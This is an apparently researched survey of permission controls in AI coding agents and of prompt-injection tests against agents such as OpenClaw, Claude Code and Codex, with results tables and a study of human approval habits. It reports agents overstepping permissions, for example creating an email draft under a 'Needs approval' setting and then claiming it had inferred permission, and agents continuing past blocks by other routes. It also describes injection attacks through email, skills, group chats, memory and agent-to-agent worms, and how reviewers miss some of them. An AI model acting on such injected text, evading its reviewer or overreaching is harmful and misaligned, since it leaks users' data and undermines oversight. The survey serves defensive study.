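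By default, an agent can usually read private data freely, and most of the protection applies when data is about to leave the machine. Auto mode can therefore leave an agent with all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Meta requires a reliable check in that case, and whether the reviewer qualifies depends on how many harmful calls it misses.

The reviewer starts by trusting the working folder and the code repositories connected to it when the session began, and treats everything else as external. By default, Claude may install software packages the project already declares, send a credential to the service it belongs to, and push code to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one. The reviewer blocks many actions, including downloading a program and running it immediately, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk, and merging a change that no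 human has approved. Claude may not start another agent that runs with neither human approval nor a sandbox.

A user can lift many of these blocks by telling Claude that an action is allowed, but the user has to name the specific danger. If someone says "you can force-push", which means overwriting the history of shared code, the block stays until they also name the branch. Permission normally covers one action. These limits make it harder for a vague instruction to authorize something the user did not foresee.

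In auto mode, Claude Code still asks the user when an ask rule applies or a tool requires the user's answer. It handles attempts to delete critical locations, such as the whole home folder, separately from the reviewer.

For some users, the new default, Auto mode, is stricter than their previous setup. In Manual mode, a developer tired of prompts might have allowed every Python command, which in practice allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Auto mode suspends such broad rules while it is on, so these commands go to the reviewer.

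A more recent change, by contrast, lets Claude Code do more without asking. On October 1, Anthropic introduced mods, plugins that can alter Claude Code's own behaviour and that Claude can write during a session. Since November 9, mods written by Claude have turned on without user approval in auto and bypass modes. A mod's own tool calls don't prompt the user either, even if the user has an ask rule for them. Deny rules and company policy still apply. The release note does not specify whether the automated reviewer checks these calls. Users can no longer rely on an ask rule to show them every action of a certain kind, because it may not cover mods, and a deny rule would block the action altogether.

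### Settings that arrive with a project

Coding agents read settings from the project folder as well as from the user's own files. Developers often download projects written by strangers, so a stranger may have chosen some of the settings the agent reads.

Anthropic limits how a project's settings file can change the starting mode. If the file specifies bypass mode, Claude Code ignores the setting and starts terminal sessions in Manual mode. If the file specifies auto mode, Claude Code also ignores the setting, but uses the product's built-in default instead of the mode in the user's personal settings. This was a sensible precaution when the built-in default was Manual. Now that the default is auto mode, a literal reading of the rule suggests that a project file specifying auto mode could still put a user who prefers Manual into auto mode. A project can also select some other modes directly,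 including one that accepts file edits in the working folder without asking the user.

Anthropic has been limiting what project files can do. Since September 29, they can no longer widen or turn off a sandbox that an administrator requires. In October, Anthropic stopped them from turning on Claude in Chrome, which lets the agent operate the user's browser. On November 6, it stopped them from restarting a server-side review that the user had turned off elsewhere.

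Other features depend on a trust dialog, in which the user confirms that a folder is trustworthy. Since October 22, the command that uploads a repository for a detailed code review prompts for this confirmation in a terminal and does not run if nobody can answer, unless a script declares the folder trusted. From November 6, the user has to confirm trust in a folder added to a session, in a separate dialog, before that folder can register a source of plugins. Both changes make the user's answer matter more, but the user usually has to give it before reading much of the project, so it is weak evidence that they meant to allow everything that follows from it.

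### Scheduled and background work

OpenClaw wakes itself every 30 minutes by default. Claude Code can schedule work as a routine, which runs at set times, often in Anthropic's cloud, or as a loop, in which a session wakes again after a delay. Since November 6, a self-paced loop has ended when a turn finishes without scheduling another. Before that, Claude Code added a wake-up as a fallback.

Routines can do more without approval than they could at the end of summer. Much of the change concerns artifacts, the pages that Claude writes and publishes for its user. In mid-September, Anthropic let a routine republish an existing page that the user could edit, while first publications, public pages and deletions still needed approval. On October 6, it stopped requiring approval for new pages that only the user can see. Pages that request connectors, which link Claude to outside services, still need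 approval. These exceptions seem reasonable because a mistake on a private page is unlikely to expose anything to a stranger.

The connectors given to the routine are a greater concern. On November 3, Anthropic added a warning for cases where a new cloud routine receives connectors that the user did not ask for. The warning includes instructions for removing them, but the user still has to do so. A routine that summarizes a code project each day, for example, has no obvious need for access to the user's mailbox. If it has that access, an instruction hidden in the project could cause the agent to leak private email while nobody is watching.

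Claude Code also has rules for prompts that nobody answers. When Claude tries a dangerous deletion in auto mode, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer, then refuses and suggests a safer form of the command. A setting added on November 6 lets users have Claude Code immediately refuse any call that would otherwise wait for approval. If Anthropic's server reviews the actions and gives no verdict on one, Claude Code refuses that action.

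These rules favour safety for each action, but a block doesn't necessarily end the task. In an interactive session, approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A scripted run may have no prompt to fall back on, in which case the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working. Claude can then look for another route, and safety then depends on the reviewer catching the next attempt as well.

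In late September, Anthropic set a separate time limit on background commands, 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. Three days later it confined the limit to unattended sessions, such as scripts and cloud tasks, where it still ends forgotten processes. Developers at the screen can now leave long jobs running.

Because many people can read the same conversation in Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's agent for Slack also needs a rule for whose approval counts. Since October 14, when the agent needs permission to use a connector, it shows a private card to the person concerned, who can allow the action once or deny it. Colleagues see only that the agent is waiting. In OpenClaw, by contrast, everyone who may message an agent shares its authority. The Slack agent can also answer in channels shared with another organisation if an administrator turns this on.

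### Testing five agents as a user would

Michael and Roesner studied the behavior of five agents: the Claude chatbot, Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account and searched the menus for permission settings. They then gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder.

Next they assigned tasks that the permissions should have allowed, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting in a fresh session. Finally, they revoked the permission and tried again to see whether the agent still had access. When a test gave a surprising result, they reran it before reporting the result. The method can reveal a setting that doesn't work as its label suggests, but it covers few tasks.

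ChatGPT's two modes handled permissions differently. In chat mode, the user had to approve every action that a permission setting covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Agent mode, in which the model controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The user had no chance to approve or deny actions there, even those that needed permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail. OpenAI may run checks inside agent mode that users cannot see.

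Claude in Chrome, a browser agent, has finer controls. Since October 9, Anthropic has made it ask before browser actions in all VS Code sessions, and a user can allow an individual site for the rest of the session. Auto mode is looser. Since September, calls that the reviewer approves can skip the browser extension's separate check on each site. By default, the reviewer lets Claude open an address that the user named but blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to a different site.

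The Claude chatbot offered a choice of "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of what the software did. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

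An unsent draft does little harm, and a user who asks for one has arguably agreed to it. But the "Needs approval" label is a problem because a user who selects it expects to see each action before the agent takes it. The only stricter choice was to block the tool completely.

Michael and Roesner found no way within the Cowork app to revoke permission to read or delete files in a folder once a user had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but the old session stayed in the history and regained its access when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could end that access permanently only through operating-system controls or by uninstalling the app.

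Codex disclosed its automated reviewer, Auto-review, more clearly. It had its own setting and was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. However, it applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have it approve shell commands while approving email actions themselves.

Their broader criticism is that these products push users towards two poor options: answering a stream of prompts, or handing decisions to a model whose rules they cannot see or change. The prompts also gave users less control than they seemed to, because a model behind them could approve actions, as it did in the Claude chatbot, or refuse them. ChatGPT, for example, refused a user's request to send an email whose text imitated a common injection attack.

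### What has changed since the tests

Anthropic's October announcement affects the chatbot result most directly. In spring, a model approved some actions even though the setting implied that the user would. If the new default works as announced, the apps now tell users that an automated check reviews their agent's actions, which removes much of the surprise for people who never change the settings. The announcement doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately selects "Needs approval" for a connector, which is the case Michael and Roesner tested.

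The announcement matters less for Cowork because it changes who approves new actions, while Cowork's problem was access already given. Anthropic separately tightened Cowork's cloud sessions in October. Customers can attach hooks, small programs that run at set points and may approve a request in the user's place. In auto mode, one type of hook can no longer approve shell commands in those sessions, and when a hook allows a call to an outside tool, the reviewer or a person now has to decide anyway.

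According to Anthropic, OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic's August post. The spring tests are still good evidence of how the Auto-review setting is designed, but not of how the current reviewer decides.

The complaint about hidden rules applies less to Claude Code, which was not among the five agents tested. Anthropic lets users print the reviewer's full list of default rules, see recent blocks, add their own rules and require a prompt for chosen commands. Users can therefore learn what the reviewer is supposed to stop, but they can't predict each decision because a model applies the rules.

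A separate survey suggests that the problems extend beyond these five products. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang examined 18 web agents in *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, Zhang and Wang found permissions that were too coarse, options for revoking access that were missing or deceptive, and system access that was broader than what users had authorised in a dialog.

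Cowork's deletion request is an example of that gap, because its warning led users to expect that starting a new task would end the permission.

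## Tests of agents against hostile web pages, tools and messages

Permission settings show which actions need approval, but not how often a hostile email or web page gets an agent to do something harmful. HiddenLayer's researchers showed that a single web page could take over OpenClaw, but they gave no success rate. During 2026, several research groups ran hundreds of attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents. They measured success rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the channel, the model and how much work went into the attack.

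### How researchers build a test

Researchers give the agent a legitimate task, such as checking an inbox, and put hostile content in one channel that it will read during the task. They decide in advance what counts as harm, then run the agent to see how often that harm follows.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw on a server with working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Each of the 169 test cases combines a channel, a way of presenting the attack and a goal. In one case, an email describes sending a summary of the private inbox to an outside address as part of an approved workflow. An attack counted as successful only if the hostile text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged the runs, and the researchers also checked sent mail, transaction records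 and logs.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) planted unique fake credentials in the agent's workspace. They used a program instead of a judging model to search for the credentials in nine places, including replies, outgoing messages and logs. This method gives the same result every time, though it could miss a credential that the agent had encoded before sending.

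A good test also includes harmless cases, because an agent that refused every task would otherwise get a perfect score. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents, has 35 cases with hostile content and 10 without.

A model can respond differently to the same input, so repeated runs matter. Zhao and colleagues ran each case once per model. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, ran each case three times and recorded the majority outcome. Under that rule, an attack that works once in three tries counts as a failure, although an attacker who can send three emails might need only one to work.

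Researchers can test agents with fixed attacks, which they write once and use unchanged, or adaptive attacks, which they revise against the defence under test until one gets through or they give up. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. In *SkillJect* (2026), plain hostile instructions in skill files never succeeded on OpenClaw with any of the models tested, but automatically optimised versions did. A team that had tried only the plain instructions could have concluded that OpenClaw was immune.

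Testing with fixed attacks can also overstate how well a defence works if the defence was built around those attacks. Zhao and colleagues added an input filter and rules for tool calls to OpenClaw, and the attack success rate with GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. But they had written seven of the rules to protect the kinds of resources their own attacks targeted, and they counted an attack as stopped if the rules sent it to a person for review. They do not claim that the defence provides general protection.

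### Dangerous requests to OpenClaw and its variants

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of OpenClaw and five related products: AutoClaw from Zhipu, QClaw from Tencent, KimiClaw from Moonshot AI, MaxClaw from MiniMax and ArkClaw from Volcano Engine. The 205 test cases fall into 13 categories that follow the stages of a network intrusion. Most cases give the agent dangerous instructions directly, so they mainly test what it will agree to do.

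The table gives the share of cases in which each agent did what the attacker wanted. The OpenClaw column is for GPT-5.4 mini.

| Category | Cases | OpenClaw | KimiClaw | ArkClaw | QClaw | AutoClaw | MaxClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information on a target | 14 | 71% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 93% | 50% |
| Obtaining tools for an attack | 14 | 0% | 57% | 0% | 57% | 71% | 0% |
| Entering a network | 11 | 18% | 27% | 9% | 27% | 64% | 0% |
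| Running malicious code | 12 | 0% | 50% | 58% | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Keeping access after a restart | 20 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 10 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| Avoiding detection | 28 | 14% | 29% | 36% | 36% | 57% | 18% |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 0% | 14% | 21% | 86% | 57% | 7% |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 55% | 69% | 76% | 83% | 76% | 48% |
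| Moving to other machines | 12 | 8% | 67% | 8% | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| Collecting sensitive data | 11 | 9% | 27% | 27% | 55% | 27% | 9% |
| Sending data out | 15 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 80% | 13% | 0% |
| Causing damage | 15 | 20% | 33% | 20% | 13% | 27% | 13% |
| All categories | 205 | 19% | 41% | 30% | 55% | 50% | 16% |

The highest rates are mostly for requests to gather information and explore the system, which are also the hardest to interpret. For example, a request to list a machine's network connections counts as an attack here, but administrators do this every day. With GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw carried out 40 of the 205 requests. These included 26 of the 43 requests in these two categories and 14 of the 162 (about 9%) in the other eleven categories.

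Comparisons between products are more informative when the model is the same. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 50 requests and KimiClaw 84. The gap was widest for moving to other machines, at 8% for OpenClaw and 67% for KimiClaw. KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around the model, including how readily that software continues through several steps and calls more tools.

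The differences among the other products are harder to explain because their models differ too. QClaw, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, had the highest rates for stealing credentials and sending data out. The table can't show how much of that came from the model and how much from Tencent's software.

An owner might legitimately make some of these requests, so the results matter more for security when someone else can instruct the agent with the owner's authority. Zhao and colleagues found that this was possible in OpenClaw's group chats.

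### Success rates by channel

Three of the studies allow a rough comparison of channels on OpenClaw. Each range in the table runs from the most to the least resistant of five models, and each study used a different set of five.

| Channel | Zhao and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Links to code repositories | 50–100% | not tested | not tested |
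| Skills | not tested | 55–90% | 54–77%, including plugins |
| Stored memory and settings | not tested | not tested | 10–78% |
| Email | 2–20% | 45–75% | included with documents |
| Documents | 0–50% | not tested | 17–67% |
| Web pages | 0–20% | 20–60% | not tested |

In the group-chat tests, a person the owner had never approved mentioned the agent and asked it to do something harmful. All 15 attacks worked on all five models. OpenClaw's pairing step didn't help because it covers only direct messages.

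Zhao and colleagues traced the likely cause to OpenClaw's code, which passed both group messages and the owner's requests to the model under the label "user" and gave tool results a separate label. A model trained to give more weight to its user than to a web page would therefore have treated the stranger as its user. Replacing the model made no difference in these tests, but changing how the gateway labels messages might.

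Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the study, succeeded in 18 of 169 cases. Fifteen of those were in group chats, two were through code repositories and one was by email. Each model faced only four repository cases, so the result shows that such attacks can succeed but gives a poor estimate of how often.

The email results differ greatly between studies, probably in part because the attacks differed in quality. Zhao and colleagues used the same ten ready-made techniques for emails, documents and web pages. Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined their messages until they read like ordinary requests from coworkers, and the agent received them only after more than 40 turns of normal work. Differences between the models may also contribute, but a success rate for email attacks is hard to interpret without a description of the emails.

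Wei and colleagues found that skill files were the most dangerous channel for all five models on OpenClaw, followed by email and then web pages. On average, attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time through skill files, 60.5% through email and 43% through web pages. (Their published averages of 69.4%, 60.5% and 38.4% also include two other harnesses.) This order matches how much agents usually trust each source. A skill is supposed to contain instructions, so a model has less reason to be suspicious of a new instruction in one.

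The order was less stable when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on other harnesses. On Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, email attacks succeeded more often than skill attacks (62.5% versus 50%). On NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, the two succeeded equally often. With at most 40 cases per channel, a gap of 12.5 points could easily be due to chance.

Models also differed in the kinds of harm they did, which an average success rate obscures. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action in these tests, but attacks aimed at leaking data succeeded against it 65% of the time. Attacks aimed at getting GPT-5.1 to forward credentials or take destructive actions succeeded 60% to 63% of the time.

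Wei and colleagues also compared web pages that looked the same but differed in wording. Sonnet 4.6 checked other sources when a page contained instructions, but accepted false information presented as fact. Training a model to ignore outside instructions would not fix this, because in that case the page contained no instructions.

### Skills, plugins and stored memory

A skill has a main text, which the agent reads when it uses the skill, and a short description, which the harness can load into the model's general instructions when a session starts. *Skill-Inject* (2026) tests attackers who control different parts of a skill. One can add a line to the main text, another can also add a program, and a third can also write one sentence of the description. Control of the description is a concern for tools generally, because a model relies on descriptions to decide which tool to use. The tests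 also vary the general instructions. One version warns the model about malicious skills, and another tells it that the harmful action is allowed.

Niu and colleagues tested skills and stored memory on the full OpenClaw software, whereas many earlier tests had used simplified harnesses without some of these features. Their 406 tasks also cover data leaks and hostile documents. They ran the tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra security. On OpenClaw, overall success rates ranged from 21.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 69.7% with GPT-5.4.

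In some of the leak tasks, an honest user makes an ordinary request that leads the agent to expose a credential, for example by reading its own log. The overall rate therefore includes failures caused by carelessness as well as by deception.

Malicious plugins bundled with skills succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use. A plugin runs as code inside the gateway, so the attack doesn't depend on how the model responds, and a better model can't reduce the risk. The success rate on SeClaw was zero because it doesn't load such plugins, but its users lose a feature as a result.

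When skills came bundled with malicious programs, Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat unexpectedly did worse than GPT-5.4 on NemoClaw, running the harmful code in 8 of 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 declined. The user had asked the agent to run the program, and Niu and colleagues suggest that Opus may have done worse because it has a stronger tendency to follow instructions.

To test attacks on stored memory, the researchers restarted the gateway after the attack and began a new, harmless conversation. They then checked whether the planted text remained and whether it changed what the agent did. Attacks on memory and settings succeeded 10% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw and 78.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex.

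SeClaw's protections helped some models far more than others. GPT-5.4's overall rate fell from 69.7% to 21.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro became more vulnerable to hostile documents, with its rate rising from 58% to 71%. Niu and colleagues think this happened because SeClaw's more rigid tools have required fields, which Gemini filled with credentials it would have left out of a free-form message.

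Two of SeClaw's protections did little against the attacks they were meant to stop. Its memory checks reduced the attacks' success rate by about 1 percentage point, and a model that screened incoming text reduced it by about 6 points. An owner comparing products by their lists of security features would probably expect more from both.

### Heartbeats and false information

OpenClaw's heartbeats share the main session with the owner's conversations, so text an agent reads in the background can affect what it later tells the owner. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, using a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They posted false claims about software security, finance and academic references, without any hidden instructions. The agents read the posts during heartbeats, and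 the researchers then asked them related questions.

Under the most favourable conditions for the attacker, false claims misled the agent in 61% of tests within the same session. Agents saved such claims to long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims affected answers in later sessions at rates of up to 76%. Apparent agreement among other users had the strongest short-term effect. Some false claims still carried over into later sessions when the researchers mixed them with harmless posts.

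The owner may never learn where the agent got such a claim. OpenClaw doesn't show the heartbeat's intermediate steps in the chat, and it also hides the agent's reply when the agent finds nothing to report. Approval prompts would offer little help. If a false post leads the agent to recommend an unsafe version of a program, the owner may approve the installation because the recommendation looks like the result of the agent's own research.

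Zhang and colleagues tested a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Its developers later proposed removing uneventful heartbeat turns from the session record. This would reduce the exposure but not eliminate it, because background turns would still share a session with the owner's conversation.

### Messages from other agents

An agent that falls for an attack can pass it on to other agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested this with several copies of OpenClaw that had separate settings and files and could communicate only through simulated messaging channels. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and measured what the others decided to do. An attack counted as complete only if it changed an agent's startup instructions, acted after a restart and spread to agents encountered later.

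According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the full attack succeeded in 63% of attempts overall and in 82% when it spread through a malicious skill. In tests limited to five steps, attacks carried by links or skills spread for more than four steps on average, while those that relied on one agent repeating text to the next spread for about three because the wording degraded.

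The defences varied greatly in effectiveness. When each agent ran in a temporary sandbox that could not change the host's settings, no complete attack succeeded. The most specific written warning to the model cut the attack success rate only from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command stopped the immediate damage, but the agent could still keep the instructions and pass them to other agents, which might follow them under looser permissions.

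Public posts seem much less effective at spreading such instructions. *Mind Viruses* (2026) used a local imitation of Moltbook in which the hostile text appeared as the latest post in an agent's feed. Getting even one agent to act on a post was extremely difficult, and the text rarely survived being rewritten for the next agent. The result may differ from *AgentWorm*'s because a direct message invites an answer, while an agent can read a post and do nothing. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with posts, but they only needed the agent to believe a claim.

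### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The strongest published result for a commercial agent comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, 10 times each per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud.

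| Model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each |
| Recent Claude models | Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

With zero successes in 720 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 240 attempts (the 95% upper bound). This assumes that runs are independent and have the same probability *p* of success. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − *p*)^720, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%.

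But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, and a model that recognises a trick in one run will probably recognise it in the other nine. If the ten runs always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%. The appropriate figure lies between that and the bound that treats every run as independent. Combining the results of the three Claude models doesn't avoid this problem, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

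The same uncertainty affects the Codex result. Its 5.83% rate is 42 successes in 720 runs, which could have come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42. OpenAI would have a more specific problem to fix if a few attacks worked reliably than if many worked occasionally.

Claude's score is hard to credit to auto mode, which adds a reviewer and a scan of tool results for hostile instructions. In bypass mode, which has neither protection, the Claude models failed only about twice in 2,160 runs, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. The test is better evidence for Codex's reviewer, since the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell by more than two-thirds when Auto-review replaced Full Access.

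The comparison between the two companies also has limits. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and published it when announcing its new default. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI's model did worse on browser tasks, where such safeguards might have helped. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models.

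The attacks were also fixed before the test began. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested. This could have made them better suited to Claude than to GPT-5.6 Sol, or easier for newer Claude models to resist if Anthropic had since trained against similar attacks. Nobody adapted them to auto mode or Auto-review, so neither company's score measures how well its product would withstand an adaptive attacker.

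The day after the announcement, Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He worried that a project's setup instructions could tell the agent to install a malicious package, and that following them would look like ordinary development work. On August 27, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode. Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time.

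Both results can be correct. The upper bounds apply to attacks like the 72 that Trajectory Labs tried, and an attacker needs only one of a different kind. Rehberger's figure is self-reported and covers a single attack, so it doesn't show that auto mode usually fails. It does suggest that a system can score zero on a set of attacks and still be reliably vulnerable to another.

### Vendors' own tests and the prospect of a complete fix

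AI companies also publish results from injection tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers adaptive attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web. It also gives results on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark built from a public competition that attracted 1.8 million attack attempts.

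This addresses the main weakness of tests with fixed attacks, but outsiders can't easily check the results. Agent Red Teaming keeps most of its attacks private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training models on them. The few it has made public no longer work on leading models. *LivePI* is public and easier to repeat, but developers can train against it, so its scores may become less meaningful over time.

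Scores have improved, but David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection as fully as they fixed SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases. He warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection and prefers those whose makers can explain how they reduce it.

David C also points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give an early warning if someone is watching for them. Most of the tests above measure whether an attack worked, not whether anyone would have noticed the attempts before it. He says a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate even an occasional successful attack.

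## Experiments on who catches a dangerous action: people or automated reviewers

An approval prompt protects a user who reads it, understands it and is willing to refuse. Long before AI agents existed, researchers doubted that most people do this. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied how much attention Android users paid to app permissions and how well they understood them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) summarises such research as showing that people may overlook or misunderstand permissions. Studies of privacy notices found a related problem, often called privacy fatigue. One notice takes little effort to deal with, but people who tire of giving consent repeatedly may pay less attention to the next request. Psychologists call the weakening response to a repeated signal habituation.

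Coding agents can produce dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or busy they are.

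Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because many prompts give the user little information for judging the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, one of the least informative formats in use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which show them more, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users who rejected a plan were at least reading it, though some probably rejected it because they wanted different work done, not because they saw a danger.

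### How auto mode reviews a tool call

Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode for people who had stopped reading permission prompts or had turned them off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that checks most actions other than edits inside the project folder and file reads. The user can inspect those edits later through version control.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and the results of earlier calls. Removing the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer that a deletion is safe because "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Removing the results keeps most hostile text away from the reviewer. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's secret keys to a web address for validation. The reviewer never reads the file,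 but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for it.

The reviewer doesn't see some of the text, so if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a database query or the agent made it up. But when Anthropic gave the reviewer the missing text, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

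Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge a command by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer considers what the script does. The reviewer also interprets the user's permission narrowly. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

Each decision has up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the call, it reasons through the same material before answering again. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

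A separate probe screens tool results before the agent reads them. When a web page or file looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe or influence the agent despite the warning, and then produce a tool call that the reviewer classifies as safe and consistent with the user's request.

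When a main agent delegates a task to a subagent, its instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so a reviewer watching only the subagent would treat the task as authorised by the user. Auto mode therefore also reviews the task when the main agent delegates it. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it.

When the reviewer blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three consecutive blocks or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, but in the original design a scripted run with nobody to ask ended instead. Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To carry out one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.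 Organisations can add their own hard denials.

Codex's Auto-review differs from Claude Code's reviewer mainly in which actions it skips. Codex does not review actions inside its sandbox, where the operating system limits what a command can reach, while Claude Code sends most shell commands to its reviewer. The Trajectory Labs test compared the two products on prompt injection, but it did not cover the agent's own mistakes or measure how often either reviewer blocks safe work.

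### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of tool calls. The first came from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the third contained artificial attempts to send private data out.

| Error | Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe calls wrongly blocked (false positives) | 10,000 ordinary calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
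| Overreaching actions missed (false negatives) | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (false negatives) | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage caught. A developer would probably not tolerate the first stage alone, which stops one in 12 safe calls.

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain. It reflects about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

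In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

These rates are for an early version of the reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. The current default rules allow ordinary pushes there. Anthropic has also given the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, its miss rate on Apollo's attack sets fell from 12% to 7%.

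Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running Claude Code in bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully. Whether the new default makes typical users safer therefore depends on how carefully they check actions.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tried to measure this by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

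The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

Auto mode blocked 937 commands, 800 of which a tester had approved, so both caught the other 137. The testers' total gives the same answer, since they caught 143 commands and auto mode missed 6 of those. Neither caught the remaining 110 of the 1,053 commands (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

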